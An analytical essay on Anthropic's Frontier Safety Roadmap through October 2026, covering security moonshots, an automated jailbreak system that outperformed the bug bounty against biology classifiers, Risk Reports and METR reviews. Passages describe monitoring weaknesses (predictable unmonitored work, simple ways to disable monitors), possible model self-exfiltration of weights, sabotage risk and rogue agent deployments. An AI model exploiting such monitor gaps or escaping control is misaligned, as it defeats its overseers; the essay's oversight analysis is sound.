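ASL-3 required a certain level of protection, such as weights that most attackers could not steal, but most of the Roadmap goals require a piece of work, such as a report, a prototype or a new tool. Anthropic's record on the Roadmap is therefore better evidence of how much work it has done than of how much protection it has in place. For example, it could finish a prototype of a very secure research environment while its real weights remained as easy to steal as before.

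### The goals so far

The table lists the Roadmap's security and safeguards goals, and one alignment goal that Anthropic retired. It is based on Anthropic's change log up to 19 October 2026 and its archive of former goals. The confidence levels are those Anthropic stated when it set the goals.

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 (high confidence) | Met. Anthropic had started two by 2 April and set a new goal for each |
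| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 (high confidence) | Met on 29 March. Anthropic set no further goal |
| Moonshot: list what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Postponed, then "broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot: build a prototype that verifies which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 (moderate confidence) | Declared complete on 6 October |
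| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added in October |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published constitution | 1 October 2026 (moderate confidence for most of it, high for some of the testing) | Retired, partly unmet |

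Anthropic met both goals that were due in April, but it had been highly confident of meeting them, and neither required it to protect anything. One goal concerned data retention. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations, which makes misuse harder to detect. After finishing its report for that goal, Anthropic began a major project to change how it keeps data for certain future models. It decided not to set a public deadline, explaining that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". By its own account, Anthropic can sometimes carry out a large safeguards project without a public goal.

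The constitution in the last row is Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have, and is separate from the rules used to train the classifiers. Anthropic had promised to update the public text within 90 days of any relevant internal change. In July, before retiring this goal, it loosened the terms so that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification. If the company changed the text on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 August, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 October.

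By October, Anthropic had done much of what its alignment goal required, but it had not tested its alignment arguments as extensively as intended. It had also, reasonably, stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic has not yet set a new alignment goal and says it is still considering which goals would be most effective.

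When it published the Roadmap, Anthropic said it would try not to make a goal less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a goal was changed for that reason. If a team is too small to finish two projects, the company can truthfully say that it chose to finish the more important one.

Anthropic also said it would set new goals whenever it achieved old ones. In October it replaced a completed policy goal with two new ones and expanded its list of security improvements to cover the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. But it set no new goals with target dates to follow the red-teaming and moonshot work. The number of open goals for security and safeguards, including the one on central records, has fallen from six to three.

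### Beating the bug bounty

The red-teaming goal is the best one to examine closely, because Anthropic was not certain it would reach it and described in advance how it would judge the result. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. In February it said it had a technical approach in mind but that progress on a research problem was hard to predict.

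Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison covered eight forbidden questions and three generations of the biology classifiers that protect Anthropic's products. For each of the 24 combinations, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best submission from any participant. The system's result was better in 23 combinations and equal in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic concluded that the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which was the test it had set, and declared the goal complete 87 days early.

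The system had to beat the best human submission for each combination, and the average would have been much easier to beat.

The 24 results are less independent than they look. If the system and the best participants were equally good, and each result were a separate coin toss, the system would get 23 wins and no losses by luck about once in eight million tries. But one trick may work on all eight questions. In that case there are only three independent comparisons, one for each generation of classifier, and the system would win all three by luck one time in eight. The strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, and it depends on how many different attacks the system found.

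Anthropic also doesn't explain in the announcement how it scored the attacks. A win could mean that the system extracted a complete set of instructions where the best participant got a fragment, or that it extracted just one more useful sentence than the participant did. The difference in speed is also hard to interpret, because people who enter a bounty often work on it in their spare time, while software can run all night. Anthropic says it plans to publish a fuller account.

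The comparison covered only biology classifiers, although the original goal was an internal method focused on both chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may consider the method general enough to cover both, but it did not say so when it declared the goal complete.

Even if the system is as good as Anthropic says, it is an improvement in attacking the classifiers, which become stronger only if staff fix the weaknesses it finds. If the system got full answers, somebody else with a similar system might be able to beat the production classifiers in two days. Finding these weaknesses first is valuable, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement how many Anthropic has fixed.

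The early finish is weak evidence that publishing the goal sped up the work. Anthropic already had a plan when it set the goal. An automated attacker should also improve as the underlying models do, and Anthropic's models improved a great deal in 2026. The company would have wanted a cheaper way to test its classifiers even if it had promised nothing. Internal plans from January would help separate these causes, especially if they gave the project a later date or fewer staff.

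### What became of the moonshots

Anthropic's "moonshots" are security projects that might protect it against the world's best-resourced attackers. Its February list of candidates included keeping weights encrypted throughout research, continuously vetting staff in high-risk roles, and letting researchers use models only through software that hides the weights. By 2 April it had chosen two projects and set more detailed goals for them.

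Anthropic planned to simulate, on a very small scale, how its research would work on isolated networks with a few tightly limited connections to the outside. The first phase was to list the necessary components and estimate their cost and timing by 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It wanted to use the staff and resources to speed up its list of ordinary security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years.

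This was probably a good decision. Karnofsky had worried that prominent projects were drawing effort away from routine security, and here the company moved effort back toward it. By early May, according to the log, Anthropic was describing some of its security work in terms of a Roadmap goal, which may help to explain the April reassignment of engineers. But the reassignment had begun a month earlier, so managers may have fitted the goal to a decision they had already made.

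By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and run work in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It had also looked at which systems would take longest to change, and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into its real systems. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", despite its scepticism in May.

However, the goal had also called for matching physical security, which Anthropic did not focus on, "in favor of other work". Buildings are among the slowest parts of high-assurance security, so the unfinished physical security may be the part that most needed an early start. Adding data-centre security to the July 2027 goal partly makes up for this. Anthropic has not published the cost and timing estimates, or a date for its plan to run models in isolation.

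The second project concerned tampering. An attacker who got into Anthropic's systems might alter or replace a model without stealing its weights, so Anthropic wanted to be able to check that each answer came from the particular set of weights it had approved. It originally called this technique "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to reach high assurance and the old name was too narrow. Its prototype runs on real traffic. During the project, Anthropic also began signing all the text its models process internally to detect changes, and has already found one harmless fault this way. Inference verification could expose sabotage, but it would do little to stop a thief from copying the weights.

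The moonshots are the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's view that achievable goals work better than remote ones. By his account, work on protection against state attackers lost its focus under the old policy. Under the Roadmap, Anthropic set two small, definite tasks and had working prototypes about six months after choosing them. But these tasks were far easier than the old requirement. Anthropic could also have set them in 2024 as steps towards ASL-4 while keeping the stop condition, so the results support setting definite goals but don't show that removing the stop condition helped.

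### What the Risk Reports disclose

Anthropic's other replacement for the stop condition is the Risk Report. A bad finding in the report can embarrass the company, but it doesn't automatically stop anything.

The August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July and deals with weight security in an appendix. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity blog, points out that offensive hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold because it isn't one of the four dangers that the RSP covers. The commentary still describes hacking as the biggest cause of changes throughout the document, including in the appendix on weight security and the decision on data retention. The threat of cyberattacks may therefore have influenced the data project, which began as a Roadmap goal, more than the Roadmap did.

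Mowshowitz describes the protection of the weights as "still stuck at ASL-3". This matters more as Anthropic gives AI agents more of its internal work, because the report also considers whether a model might copy its own weights out of the company. ASL-3 does not cover employees who can reach the systems that process the weights. An AI agent with the same access is in much the same position, although the policy's definition was written for people. Anthropic argues that it would detect and contain such an escape, but Mowshowitz is not convinced that it could reliably stop one in future.

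That argument depends partly on monitoring, which seems to have improved since February, judging by Mowshowitz's account of the August report. One monitor now checks the reasoning of models that most employees use. A second checks a quarter of the potentially risky steps in the most common programming tools, and researchers read about 50 full records a week. In February Anthropic was checking at least a tenth of code edits and commands, and a researcher was reading about 20 records. The categories aren't quite the same, but this looks like progress towards the goal of keeping and analysing central records.

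Anthropic also disclosed weaknesses in its monitoring. A model that understood the system well could predict some of the work that would go unmonitored, and there were simple ways to turn the monitoring off. A second stage of filtering reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A METR employee tested the system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz found this reassuring at first, then realised that Anthropic had known about worse ones. The report also described a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring.

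Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be useful, but these disclosures changed his mind. A company that only wanted to look safe would probably have left many of them out. He also notes that Anthropic later raised a February risk rating from "very low" to "low". This shows that Anthropic was willing to correct itself, but also that it came to judge its first assessment under the new system too favourable.

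### Who checks the reports

Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust can also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. When the August report came out, the Trust had not requested a review. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one for the next report.

Anthropic had Claude review the August report. According to The Next Web, Claude concluded that an incident Anthropic had removed from the public version was important and could be published in some form. This kind of check is unusual, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a verdict that went against it. But Anthropic trained Claude and decides what to do with its advice.

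METR has carried out more independent reviews outside the Trust's new process. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a separate assessment of whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work at Anthropic. METR saw the unredacted text, including five passages withheld from the public, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

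METR then reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

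Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. One crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would hardly show that the risk was very low. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether the model needed ASL-4 protections, and METR thought this might have nudged them towards lower answers.

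Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR learned this from private correspondence, and readers of the public report could not have known it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and published a second version of its review on that assumption.

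The review shows why access matters, but it had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which METR attributes to the process still being a pilot. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details. The review did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons or the appendix on weight security, so it can't show whether the company's egress limits work.

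A broader assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had more direct access to private information than in its earlier reviews and more freedom over what it published. It focused on "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without their developer's permission, and expected these to become substantially harder to stop within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

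### Better goals or a stronger penalty?

Karnofsky expects specific, achievable goals to make up for a weaker penalty. He thinks a goal that a company's teams will plan around is worth giving up a threat that nobody quite believes.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, has a different complaint. He accepts that a company can have softer goals alongside firm commitments, but when version 3.0 came out, he argued that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. It promises to make a good argument that a release is safe, and it judges that argument itself. He thought the Roadmap described Anthropic's worries and plans, with some good details but nothing likely to bind the company in an important way. In his view, if Anthropic cares about safety, it will mostly do what it already believes is right.

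By August he was more favourable towards Anthropic but hadn't changed his mind about commitments. He wrote that he takes its rules seriously but no longer literally. He would expect the company to change a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically fell short. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed like good release decisions. He still wanted companies to honour a threshold even when it seemed not to matter, because they are likely to rationalise when hurrying to release something.

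The first eight months of the Roadmap give each of them some support. Anthropic did substantial work on its goals, including one it wasn't sure it could achieve. It also postponed one goal, left part of it undone, and retired another, without any obvious penalty. Outsiders who had relied on the physical security work would have been disappointed, as were those who relied on the promise to pause.

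Anthropic's public log keeps the old wording, the dates and the reasons for these changes, so the company can't abandon a goal quietly. This is more open than how it dropped its promise to publish tests for ASL-4, which it didn't mention in its summary of that version. But the log only deters changes if somebody complains about them, and a four-month delay to an internal feasibility study is unlikely to attract press coverage.

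### The problem of easy goals

A company that sets its own targets can reach them by choosing easy ones. This can happen without dishonesty, since managers prefer to announce projects that are already going well.

A hypothetical company has ten possible projects. It has a 95% chance of finishing each of the first five on time, whether or not it announces them. It has a 40% chance of finishing each of the other five on time, which a public goal would raise to 60%. If it publishes the five easy goals, it will meet 4.75 of them on average, the same as if it had announced nothing. If it publishes the five hard ones, it will meet three on average, one more than it would have without the announcement. The company would get a better grade for publishing the easy goals, even though only the hard ones would act as a forcing function.

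Anthropic's stated confidence helps to correct for this. It was highly confident of meeting the two April goals, so they are close to the easy kind and provide little evidence of the Roadmap's effect. The red-teaming goal is more informative because Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it. But a company also chooses how confident to sound, and it looks better if it beats a cautious forecast.

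Vague wording creates a similar problem. Anthropic introduces its largest security goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link, yet it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list. If the list had 30 items, Anthropic could meet the goal by finishing 25, and an attacker could still get in through one of the other five. Those five would probably be the hardest, since teams tend to finish easier tasks first.

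The Trust could reduce this problem, because it receives the unredacted Roadmap. Before Anthropic publishes a goal, the Trust could ask how far the work has already got and when the company would expect to finish it without a public deadline. It could then have someone outside the company grade the result. The two goals due on 1 January 2027 would be a good place to start, because their wording leaves Anthropic a lot of room to declare success. Anthropic describes one as "moving toward" a state in which it monitors everything, and says that work on the other will begin with possible cyberattacks on only some of its products.
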